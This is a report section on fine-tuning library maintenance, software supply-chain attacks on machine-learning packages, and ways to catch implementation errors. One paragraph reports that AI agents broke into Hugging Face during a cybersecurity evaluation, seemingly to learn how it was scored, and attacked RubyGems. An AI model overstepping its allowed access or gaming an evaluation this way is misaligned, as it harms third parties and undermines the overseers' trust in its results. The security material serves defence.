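People who stayed with Gym gradually ran into problems with other software. Version 0.21, which many research projects specified, fails to install with newer versions of Python's packaging tools because of an error in its list of requirements. Gym also doesn't support NumPy 2, a basic package for numerical work. Someone who wants to repeat an old experiment may first have to install a whole set of outdated software.

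Even so, Gym's users were relatively lucky, because the volunteers already knew the code, kept most of the interface and had time to build an organization. Trlx had no comparable successor, and torchtune's users were sent to a successor with a different purpose.

### Company backing or volunteers

A company can provide full-time staff and enough GPUs to test a library at scale, which volunteers rarely have. It can also find faults by using the library itself. But the company's interests determine how long this support lasts. Meta ended torchtune while it was still popular, and NVIDIA replaced NeMo-Aligner when it wanted a different design.

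No company maintains OpenRLHF, which has been public since August 2023, yet it has continued after active work on trlX, NeMo-Aligner and torchtune ended. This is weak evidence that volunteers are more reliable in general. Volunteer projects that failed early are easy to overlook, and the list of discontinued libraries contains mostly company projects partly because companies started most of the well-known ones.

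OpenRLHF also shows how hard it is to tell whether a project's development has paused or ended. Pan found no commits to its main branch between 17 September 2026 and mid-October. But its developers added a new training method that September, and its project page advertises a new system called Molt for training larger models. A month without changes is weak evidence of abandonment, especially for a small team. However, no employer has promised to replace OpenRLHF's most active contributor if that person leaves.

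TRL's position is stronger in this respect, because Hugging Face has replaced maintainers before and benefits when TRL's users publish models on its site. TRL would also be harder to replace than torchtune. If Hugging Face stopped maintaining it, Unsloth's and Axolotl's developers would have to maintain a copy of its code or write their own. Both teams have a strong reason to do so, and the open-source license allows them to copy the code. Unsloth's developers already modify much of the code they use.

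A foundation can separate control of a project from any one company. The PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, began accepting other projects in April 2025, according to its *Driving the Future of Open Source AI*. DeepSpeed, vLLM and Ray all joined that year, so a neutral foundation now hosts several layers beneath the fine-tuning libraries. None of the six main libraries in this section appears to belong to a foundation.

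Joining a foundation would make it easier for new maintainers to keep a project's name and accounts, which Gym's volunteers couldn't do, but it wouldn't guarantee anyone's salary. DeepSpeed still needs people from Microsoft or elsewhere to review its code, and a company can withdraw its employees from a foundation's project as easily as from its own.

AI-written pull requests have already overwhelmed the maintainers of Transformers, and fine-tuning libraries may face the same problem. In the year to November 2026, 173 people opened 360 pull requests in LLaMA-Factory, and its maintainers merged 83, or 23%. In the year to late summer 2025, TRL's maintainers merged 55% of the pull requests in that project. The difference may have nothing to do with AI, since the projects have different rules and some pull requests were still open.

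AI coding tools can also help maintainers. LLaMA-Factory's code includes instructions for two of them, and one, Copilot, is credited with five commits. Such tools could make it easier to update an abandoned library for a new model or a new version of PyTorch. Someone who used them to revive torchtune would still need access to its package name. Otherwise, users would have to change the scripts that download it hundreds of thousands of times a month.

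## How an attack on one package reaches many models

Anyone who can publish under a popular package's name can run code on the machines of everyone who installs the next version. Attackers have exploited this repeatedly, including with packages that people use to train or run AI models. There seem to be no reports of a malicious release of TRL, verl or OpenRLHF. But each library installs many other packages, and malware in any of those would have the same access.

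### From one stolen token to thousands of machines

These supply-chain attacks often start with a stolen token, a string of characters that lets a program act on someone's behalf. The attacker uses it to publish a new version of the package that contains malware. If an installation script doesn't specify a version, pip normally fetches the latest one, and automated tests may do this many times a day. The malware then runs with the user's permissions, during installation or when a program imports the package.

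A machine used for fine-tuning often holds training data, model weights, and tokens for cloud services and the Hugging Face Hub. An attacker with an upload token could replace a published model and so reach people who never installed the infected package. The malware may also find tokens for publishing other packages. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cycle in which each infected package provides the credentials for the next attack.

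Attackers compromised LiteLLM, a package that gives programs a single interface to many companies' models, through its build process, which automatically installed the newest version of a security scanner called Trivy. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* reports that the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy that copied LiteLLM's publishing credentials. On 24 March 2026 they used these credentials to upload two infected versions of LiteLLM. The source code on GitHub stayed clean, as *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* points out, so reading it would not have revealed the attack.

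PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the infected versions in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before it blocked them. LiteLLM normally had about 1,700 installations a minute, so the share that fetched the newest version was roughly

$$\frac{119{,}000}{1{,}700 \times 152} \approx 46\%$$

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports a much shorter exposure, about 40 minutes. The number of victims is also uncertain, because many downloads were probably automated tests on temporary machines. Those machines can still hold valuable credentials, as LiteLLM's own build process did.

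### The xz backdoor

Attackers can also get publishing rights by volunteering. Lasse Collin alone maintained XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan submitted a harmless patch, followed by many more. According to Dark Reading's *Attacker Social-Engineered Backdoor Code Into XZ Utils*, other accounts joined in from April 2022. Kaspersky describes three identities, including Jia Tan, that pressed Collin to hand over the project that summer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited his work on xz and that it was an unpaid hobby.

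Jia Tan eventually became co-maintainer and, as The Intercept (2024) explains, could then add code without anyone's approval. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on many Linux servers. Jia Tan hid part of it in binary test files, which reviewers can't easily read. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor after noticing that remote logins took about half a second longer than usual. Freund disclosed it on 29 March, before it had reached the stable versions of most Linux systems.

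In *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, Cox describes the xz attack as apparently the first serious known supply-chain attack on widely used open-source software. That is debatable, because in 2018 the maintainer of event-stream, a popular JavaScript package, handed it over to a volunteer who added code to steal bitcoin. In both cases, the attacker offered help to someone who no longer had much time for the project. A fine-tuning library with few reviewers could be vulnerable in the same way, although there is no sign that anyone has tried this.

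### Attacks close to machine learning

| Package | Use | Date | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton | Part of PyTorch's nightly test versions | 25–30 December 2022 | Up to five days |
| Ultralytics | Computer vision | 4–7 December 2024 | About 12 hours for the first of four versions |
| LiteLLM | Access to many companies' models | 24 March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes, according to PyPI |
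| PyTorch Lightning | Training | 30 April 2026 | A security company flagged it after 18 minutes |
| mistralai | Access to Mistral's models | 12 May 2026 | About 3 hours |
| LiteLLM | Access to many companies' models | 21 October 2026 | About 1 hour 43 minutes on PyPI |

In the PyTorch attack, someone uploaded a package named torchtriton to PyPI, which didn't require a stolen account. PyTorch's developers distributed the real torchtriton from their own archive, but when users installed a nightly version of PyTorch on Linux, pip chose the one from PyPI. PyTorch (2022) reported that the fake package could send out login keys, system information and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder, but only if a program explicitly imported it. Stable versions of PyTorch were unaffected. According to Wiz (2022), the fake package's creator denied any malicious intent and said the data had been deleted.

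The attack on PyTorch Lightning, a general training library, came closest to fine-tuning. Semgrep's *Shai-Hulud Themed Malware Found in the PyTorch Lightning AI Training Library* (2026) says that teams fine-tuning language models often have the package installed because another package depends on it. Two infected versions stole credentials as soon as a program imported them. Hopper (2026) reports that the package averages 311,000 downloads a day, or about 3,900 in 18 minutes, though users who had pinned an older version would not have received the malware.

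It isn't clear how the attacker gained access. Safety's *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise* concludes that someone used valid publishing credentials outside the normal release process, but doesn't establish whether they came from a leaked token, an account or a developer's computer. Lightning AI, the company behind the library, was still investigating when it last updated its advisory on 12 May. OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026), which reproduces the advisory, lists the package as `pytorch-lightning`, while Semgrep and Hopper name `lightning`, so users who check only one name could miss the compromise.

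The Mistral case involved a worm, which spreads automatically. Mistral (2026) found that it had affected a developer's device but not the company's infrastructure. The same campaign infected more than 170 JavaScript packages, according to a summary by LiteLLM. *A Poisoned Xinference Package Targets AI Inference Servers* (2026) reports another attack, in which three malicious versions of Xinference, a program for running models, were found on 22 April. Fadilpašić (2026) describes an attack in November, when attackers published two credential-stealing versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework Python package on PyPI about half an hour apart.

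### Vulnerable code and copied flaws

Attackers can also exploit genuine software without publishing a malicious package. Ray, which many reinforcement learning libraries depend on, accepted jobs without a login. Its developer, Anyscale, didn't consider this a vulnerability because it expected people to run Ray only on trusted networks. But some users left their clusters open to the internet. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been exploiting such clusters for seven months, stealing credentials and using the hardware to mine cryptocurrency.

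LLaMA-Factory versions up to 0.9.3 could run malicious code hidden in a model file when training started. The file used pickle, a Python format that can contain instructions as well as data. PyTorch has an option that blocks such instructions, but LLaMA-Factory didn't use it when loading this file. PyTorch's developers made the option the default in January 2025, so users who upgrade are protected even if they don't know about pickle, unless the code they run turns the option off.

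Programmers also spread flaws by copying code. In November 2025, Oligo reported nearly the same unsafe use of pickle for network messages in Meta's Llama Stack, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and the rollout engines vLLM and SGLang. The SGLang file included a note that it was adapted from vLLM. Fixing the original doesn't fix copies of it, and a tool that only checks a project's list of dependencies won't find the copies.

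Default settings can be a security risk too. In *Off Guard*, Shriki (2026) examined about 3,000 LiteLLM installations on the public internet and found that 9.6% accepted a default master key or required no login. Another flaw let anyone with such access run code with full control of the host, which could expose a company's cloud credentials.

### Theft and silent changes to training

Almost all of these attacks used malware built to steal credentials. The Ultralytics attacker instead used victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024, *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*). There seems to be no public case of an attacker changing a fine-tuning library so that it secretly trained models differently.

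Python lets one package replace another's functions while a program runs, and Unsloth openly does this to speed up training. An attacker might be able to use the same technique to change how TRL trains a model without touching TRL's own code. Attackers with control of a Ray cluster could also have altered the models on it.

Theft is probably more attractive because stolen credentials are useful immediately, whereas a hidden change is useful only if somebody trains a model with it and then uses that model for something the attacker cares about. But the lack of known cases of hidden changes is weak evidence that nobody has tried. Security tools can detect malware sending stolen files over a network, but a change to the loss function needs no network traffic. Even DeepSpeed's accidental lost-gradient bug stayed in public code for a long time. Most users' tests wouldn't reveal a change that weakened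 refusals without affecting mathematics scores.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face raised the same concern, because the company maintains TRL and Transformers and hosts millions of models. OpenAI agents carried out the attack during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and found that about 700 agents took part and that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. There appears to be no public evidence that they altered any library's code. Simon Willison also links to a report that OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems, the main package archive for the Ruby programming language, in May.

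### What the defenses leave open

The simplest defense is to pin versions by listing the exact version of every package. A lock file also records a checksum for each file, so the installer rejects a file that has changed. LiteLLM's official container image had pinned dependencies and was not affected by the March attack. However, pinning only helps until the next upgrade, and users who never upgrade keep old bugs and vulnerabilities.

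Pinning a version number without a checksum gives weaker protection. Someone with a stolen token could once add a malicious file to an old release, and pip might then install it for people who had pinned that version. PyPI announced in July 2026 that it now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old. Its staff knew of no attack that had used this method. The rule doesn't stop an attacker from publishing a new version of an abandoned package, which unpinned scripts would then download.

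PyPI also recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore releases newer than a set age, such as three days. This would have blocked the infected LiteLLM and Mistral releases, which were gone within hours. It wouldn't have protected everyone from the fake torchtriton, which was available for up to five days, or from the xz backdoor, which took more than a month to discover. Cooldowns also rely on somebody examining new releases during the wait. Security companies do this automatically, but users help too. PyPI received 13 reports from users during the March LiteLLM attack, and there would be fewer such reports if everyone waited.

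Trusted publishing replaces long-lasting tokens with a short-lived credential that PyPI gives to an approved build process, such as one on GitHub. Ultralytics already used trusted publishing when it was attacked. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), the attacker tampered with stored files that the build process reused, so the approved process published the first infected versions. The attacker published the later ones with an old token that nobody had revoked. Mistral's normal release process also used trusted publishing, but GitLab's *Malicious dropper in mistralai 2.4.6 PyPI package* (2026) reports that the malicious upload bypassed it.

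Signed releases let users check who or what produced a file. PyPI's version, called an attestation, records the source repository and build process. Attestations helped investigators see that the first compromised Ultralytics versions had come through the normal process and the later ones hadn't. They are most useful if installers check them automatically, but even then a valid signature doesn't show that the code is safe.

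The October attack on LiteLLM got past several of these defenses. LiteLLM's developers had adopted trusted publishing and rebuilt their release process after March. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that somebody accidentally published in May. The team noticed the mistake quickly but never revoked the key. In October an attacker used it to enter an experimental system and steal a token belonging to the owner of the company's GitHub organization, then collected tokens from two engineers.

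A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office. The team had relaxed this rule that week to publish updates faster, so any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another. LiteLLM's own system then "built, signed and published" the malware. Jensen and Wang note that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the stricter rule anyway.

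LiteLLM now plans to give organizations private fixes for the most severe vulnerabilities before releasing them publicly, because attackers can use AI agents to identify a vulnerability from its public fix. This gives those organizations time to upgrade, but users of the public version will wait longer for the fix. A cooldown can add to the delay unless the user exempts security updates.

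## Shared code, independent implementations and ways to catch errors

When more people use the same code, a bug or a stolen token does more harm, but a fix also helps more people. More separate libraries would make fine-tuning safer only if their mistakes differed and someone compared the libraries.

### What users gain by sharing

Shared code makes results easier to compare. If two papers use the same version of a trainer with the same settings, any difference between their results must come from something else. Different libraries can produce different results for the same algorithm, as Hundal and colleagues found for PPO.

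A fix to shared code also reaches more people. The October 2024 fix for the averaging mistake reached anyone who upgraded Hugging Face's trainers, but not people who used OpenRLHF's separate code.

Having more users should also help uncover faults sooner, but mainly faults that people can see. Crashes quickly lead to bug reports, whereas a DeepSpeed bug that silently lost gradients survived for a long time despite the library's many users.

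Finally, shared libraries let people train models even if they couldn't write the code themselves. A student can run GRPO with a few lines of TRL, whereas implementing PPO well from scratch involves dozens of details. Without these libraries, many of these people would train with worse code or not at all.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Critics of relying on one system often compare it to a field of identical plants, which a single disease can destroy. One bad default in a shared library can affect thousands of models. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that relying on the same system can do harm even when the system works as intended.

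In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate algorithm, which produces the same ranking for both firms if both use it. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

Suppose there are three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0 points. In the Mallows model, a standard model of imperfect rankings, each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a constant factor below 1. If this factor is 0.50 for the firms' own rankings and 0.46 for the algorithm's, the firms put the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does 60% of the time. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

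| | Other firm uses its own ranking | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

A firm gets a better result with the algorithm than with its own ranking, whatever the other firm does. But when both use the algorithm, they average 1.236, less than the 1.241 they would average with their own rankings. The firm that chooses second must take the runner-up from the same list, with the same errors, while a separate ranking would provide a second opinion. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove, under two conditions on how rankings err, that however accurate the firms' own rankings are, some more accurate algorithm has this effect.

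The loss in this example is less than 0.5%, and later work suggests that the danger is often modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that a shared system can combine several algorithms. In its comparisons, a combined system did best, separate algorithms were a close second, and a single shared algorithm did worst.

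The model fits fine-tuning only loosely, because two people who train with TRL aren't competing for the same candidate. A closer parallel is research groups deciding which methods to develop. If they all test a method in the same library and a bug makes it look bad, they may all drop it. If they used different libraries, one group might get a better result and keep developing the method.

### Methods that suit the tools

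Available tools can also steer research even when they have no bugs. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) used the title phrase for cases where an idea wins because it suits the existing hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Good ideas that don't suit them can look like failures. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) adds that this influence can speed up progress, because people concentrate on what they can try immediately, as they did when neural networks turned out to run well on GPUs.

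DAPO's dynamic sampling, which replaces prompts that give no signal, shows how this could happen in fine-tuning. Unlike a new averaging rule, it changes how the trainer collects answers. Hugging Face marks it as unsupported in TRL's index of papers, although the six other libraries that Pan tracked include it and it was the most requested method in Pan's data. Hugging Face repeats the warning for a paper on training only the tokens the model is least certain about, because that paper's main results used full DAPO. A TRL user who wants to reproduce those results exactly has to write the code for dynamic sampling.

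Pan's counts show a similar pattern across the libraries. Of the 187 general methods that change clipping, loss averaging or the correction for off-policy data, 10 were added to at least one library, compared with only 4 of the 554 that change how the policy samples answers or how the trainer divides credit among the parts of an answer. The difference in access is probably smaller than the difference in these counts, since users can run some sampling methods without changing the library.

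### Do separately written programs fail separately?

An obvious way to catch errors in shared code is to write several implementations and compare them. Engineers proposed this for critical systems in the 1970s and called it N-version programming. Separate teams write N programs for the same task, and the system runs them all and uses the majority's answer. If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand and their failures are independent, both fail on one input in a million.

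Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification, without being allowed to discuss the work with each other. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor, producing 241 yes-or-no results for each test. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the screening wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

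If program $i$ fails with probability $p_i$ and the failures are independent, the probability that two or more programs fail on the same test is

$$P_{\text{more}} = 1 - \prod_{i}(1-p_i) - \sum_{i} p_i \prod_{j \neq i}(1-p_j)$$

The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, while the formula predicts only 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

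Failures in different programs could be strongly correlated. Program 8, from the University of Virginia, failed 323 tests, and program 20, from the University of California at Irvine, failed 936, including all 323 that program 8 failed. If their failures had been independent, they would have coincided on about 323 × 936 / 1,000,000 = 0.3 tests.

The students often made mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. More than one student overlooked one of the two arrangements in which three points lie on a straight line.

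Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several former students dismissed the experiment as casual classroom programming with small programs and inadequate testing. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed only 0.07% of tests on average. The critics' own experiments had higher failure rates, where they reported them, and had not tested statistically whether the programs failed independently. A NASA-led group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, ran such a test on 20 other programs and reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

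Knight and Leveson acknowledged that their experiment, with one task and programs of about a thousand lines or less, couldn't settle the question for all software, and they didn't conclude that multiple versions are useless. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and found that programs tended to fail on the same tests, but that voting still clearly helped. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the initial screening. Two or more of these failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Single programs failed on 387 tests on average, compared with 131 for groups of three that took a majority vote. About two thirds of the possible groups of three never failed.

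Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared failures in their own experiment came from flaws in the specification. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that experiments can't justify assuming that versions fail independently at the extreme reliability life-critical software needs. Fine-tuning libraries don't have to be that reliable, so comparing them is worthwhile if it reveals some of the large errors.

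### How independent are the libraries?

Fine-tuning libraries are less independent than the students' programs, because their developers can read and copy each other's code. Some libraries, such as Unsloth, run TRL's code, so comparing them with TRL would mostly test the settings and the code they add. Developers also work from the same papers, which can leave details open, such as which definition of the standard deviation to use. Even libraries with largely separate code shared the mistaken division by answer length in PPO.

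Comparisons are therefore most useful between libraries that share as little as possible, including the software they run on. The verl runs exposed the DeepSpeed bug because they didn't use DeepSpeed. Two libraries that both relied on it could have produced the same wrong score.

AI coding agents now make it easy to write an extra implementation just for testing. However, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on 224 programming problems and found that AI-written programs also tend to fail on the same tests. Combining five programs by majority vote raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. That figure was below 30% when one model wrote all the programs. Someone who wants an independent check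 should therefore use a different model from the one that helped write the library, and give it the paper instead of the library's code.

### Running one experiment in two libraries

Repeating an experiment in another library can show whether a conclusion depends on the code. In *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used three software setups to compare GRPO with on-policy distillation, in which the model writes answers and a stronger "teacher" model gives feedback on every token. When the teacher was a separate, ready-made model, GRPO got better results for the same amount of computation in all three setups.

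Two of the three setups were successive versions of verl, so a mistake in its GRPO code could have affected both. Their distillation code differed, because Liu and colleagues wrote their own for the older version and used verl's for the newer one. The third setup was Tinker, from the company Thinking Machines Lab. After 40 training steps on Tinker, the GRPO model scored 54.2% on AIME 2024 and the distilled model scored 1.3%. Nearly 99% of the distilled model's answers reached the length limit. Small differences between libraries are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

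The Tinker runs also used a different model and different training data. This makes the agreement more impressive, but if the results had disagreed, it would have been impossible to tell whether the library was responsible. Other choices did change the ranking. Distillation with a separate teacher did better on mathematics when the model wrote only one answer per prompt. It was also much more efficient when the teacher was a copy of the same model already trained with GRPO, not counting the training of that copy.

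Repeating an experiment in a second library requires new scripts, more GPU time and careful matching of settings. The repeat can be shorter than the main experiment, as the Tinker runs were, and it makes the most sense for a paper's central comparison.

### Comparing outputs automatically

Some errors are visible in a single training step, so finding them doesn't require a complete run. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book based on runs with one or a few GPUs, describes a check for rollout engines that takes less compute. Before adopting a faster engine, Verma gives it and the normal engine the same 100 to 500 prompts and partial answers, and measures the KL divergence between their token probabilities. The average has to be below 0.05 per token.

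One shortcut, which stored part of the engine's working memory as 8-bit numbers, scored 7.61, about 152 times the limit. The two engines disagreed about the most likely token roughly 40% of the time. Shortcuts that pass must also reduce total training time, and a model trained briefly with them must still perform well on 500 held-out problems.

Comparing the engine with the trainer could also reveal that new weights aren't reaching the engine. According to Verma, this fault leaves the reward flat and produces no error message.

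Deciding how much difference to allow is hard because correct programs can round numbers differently. In an earlier experiment with the missile problem, such differences had looked like failures, so Knight and Leveson gave every student the same function for comparing numbers with limited precision. But that limited precision also contributed to the cosine fault. Similarly, a looser library test raises fewer false alarms but misses more small errors, which can matter over a long run.

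Libraries have their own tests, though reviewers often want more. Pan found concerns about tests or documentation in 39 of the 88 merged pull requests that added recent methods. NVIDIA's developers removed NeMo-RL's first GSPO code a day after adding it, then put it back four days later with corrected tests. No public test suite seems to regularly run the same batch through TRL, verl and OpenRLHF and compare their losses and gradients.

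### Run manifests

A run manifest is a small file that records what produced a result. Verma recommends attaching one to every checkpoint and reported number. It lists the library versions, the exact model, the dataset, the random seeds and the evaluation script, along with digital fingerprints of the tokenizer and chat template, which reveal any change to them. It also records choices that a name like "GRPO" can leave unspecified: the rule for averaging the loss, whether the trainer divides the advantage by the standard deviation, and which KL estimator it uses and where.

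Verma learned the value of such records from a failed comparison. EAGLE-3 speeds up generation by using a small model to guess several tokens ahead, and the main model accepts or rejects the guesses. The acceptance rate was about 28% in one test but 0.05% in a later test with a newer version of the rollout engine. Verma could not show that the new version caused the drop because some of the original launch settings could not be recovered.

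A manifest helps people find out whether a known error affected them, though it doesn't detect errors itself. Because the exact settings weren't public, Limozin and colleagues could only assume that the DeepSpeed bug had weakened ReLIFT's baseline. If every paper came with a complete manifest, anyone could search for the affected combination.

Verma's sample manifest would not have been enough for this, because it omits DeepSpeed's version and the settings for offloading and gradient accumulation. Since it is hard to guess which details will matter, saving every setting and the version of every installed package is safer than choosing a few, and a program can do it automatically.

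### TRL's paper index and public trackers

TRL's paper index helps with a different problem, which is that the code TRL runs under a method's name can differ from the method in the paper. Hugging Face often notes which section of a paper a setting comes from, and warns about parts of the method that TRL lacks. According to Pan, TRL's maintainers ask contributors who propose a method to add an entry to the index.

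The index gives settings but generally doesn't show that TRL reproduces a paper's results with them. Entries can also go out of date. According to one entry, TRL does not average the loss over the whole accumulated batch when using gradient accumulation. This conflicts with the description of `dapo` in the GRPO trainer's documentation.

TRL's stability promise protects other projects from changes that break their programs. It does little to catch training errors, since code that computes the wrong gradient can have a stable interface. A bug fix can also change the trained model without breaking any program, so users have to check whether an upgrade affects their results.

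Pan's public tracker makes some of these changes easier to find, covering 426 additions, removals and changed defaults in the seven libraries. For example, it shows that TRL switched to per-token averaging in August 2025, a date missing from the trainer's documentation. It also links training failures to methods that address them, and to each library's settings for those methods. However, the tracker shows only that an implementation exists, not that it is correct.

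### Who would do the work

| Practice | Who would have to do it | Who does it now |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a result in another library | Researchers, before publishing | A few groups, including Limozin and colleagues and Liu, Li and colleagues |
| Comparing losses and gradients across libraries | Maintainers of several libraries, or an outside group | Apparently nobody does so regularly |
| Publishing a full run manifest | Researchers, with help from the library | Verma recommends it; no general requirement seems to exist |
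| Keeping a paper index | Contributors and maintainers | TRL |
| Tracking implementations | Someone willing to keep identifying new options | Pan, with data up to mid-October 2026 |

These checks often benefit people other than those who would have to do or fund them. A research group that repeats its experiment in another library uses GPU time that could have gone into a new paper, and may find that its result doesn't hold up. Hugging Face and ByteDance each have reasons to test their own library, but less reason to fund a test suite that covers both.

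Automatic manifests avoid much of this problem because they require little extra work from each user. Maintainers could write the code once, and everyone who upgraded would have the records, though researchers would still have to publish them.
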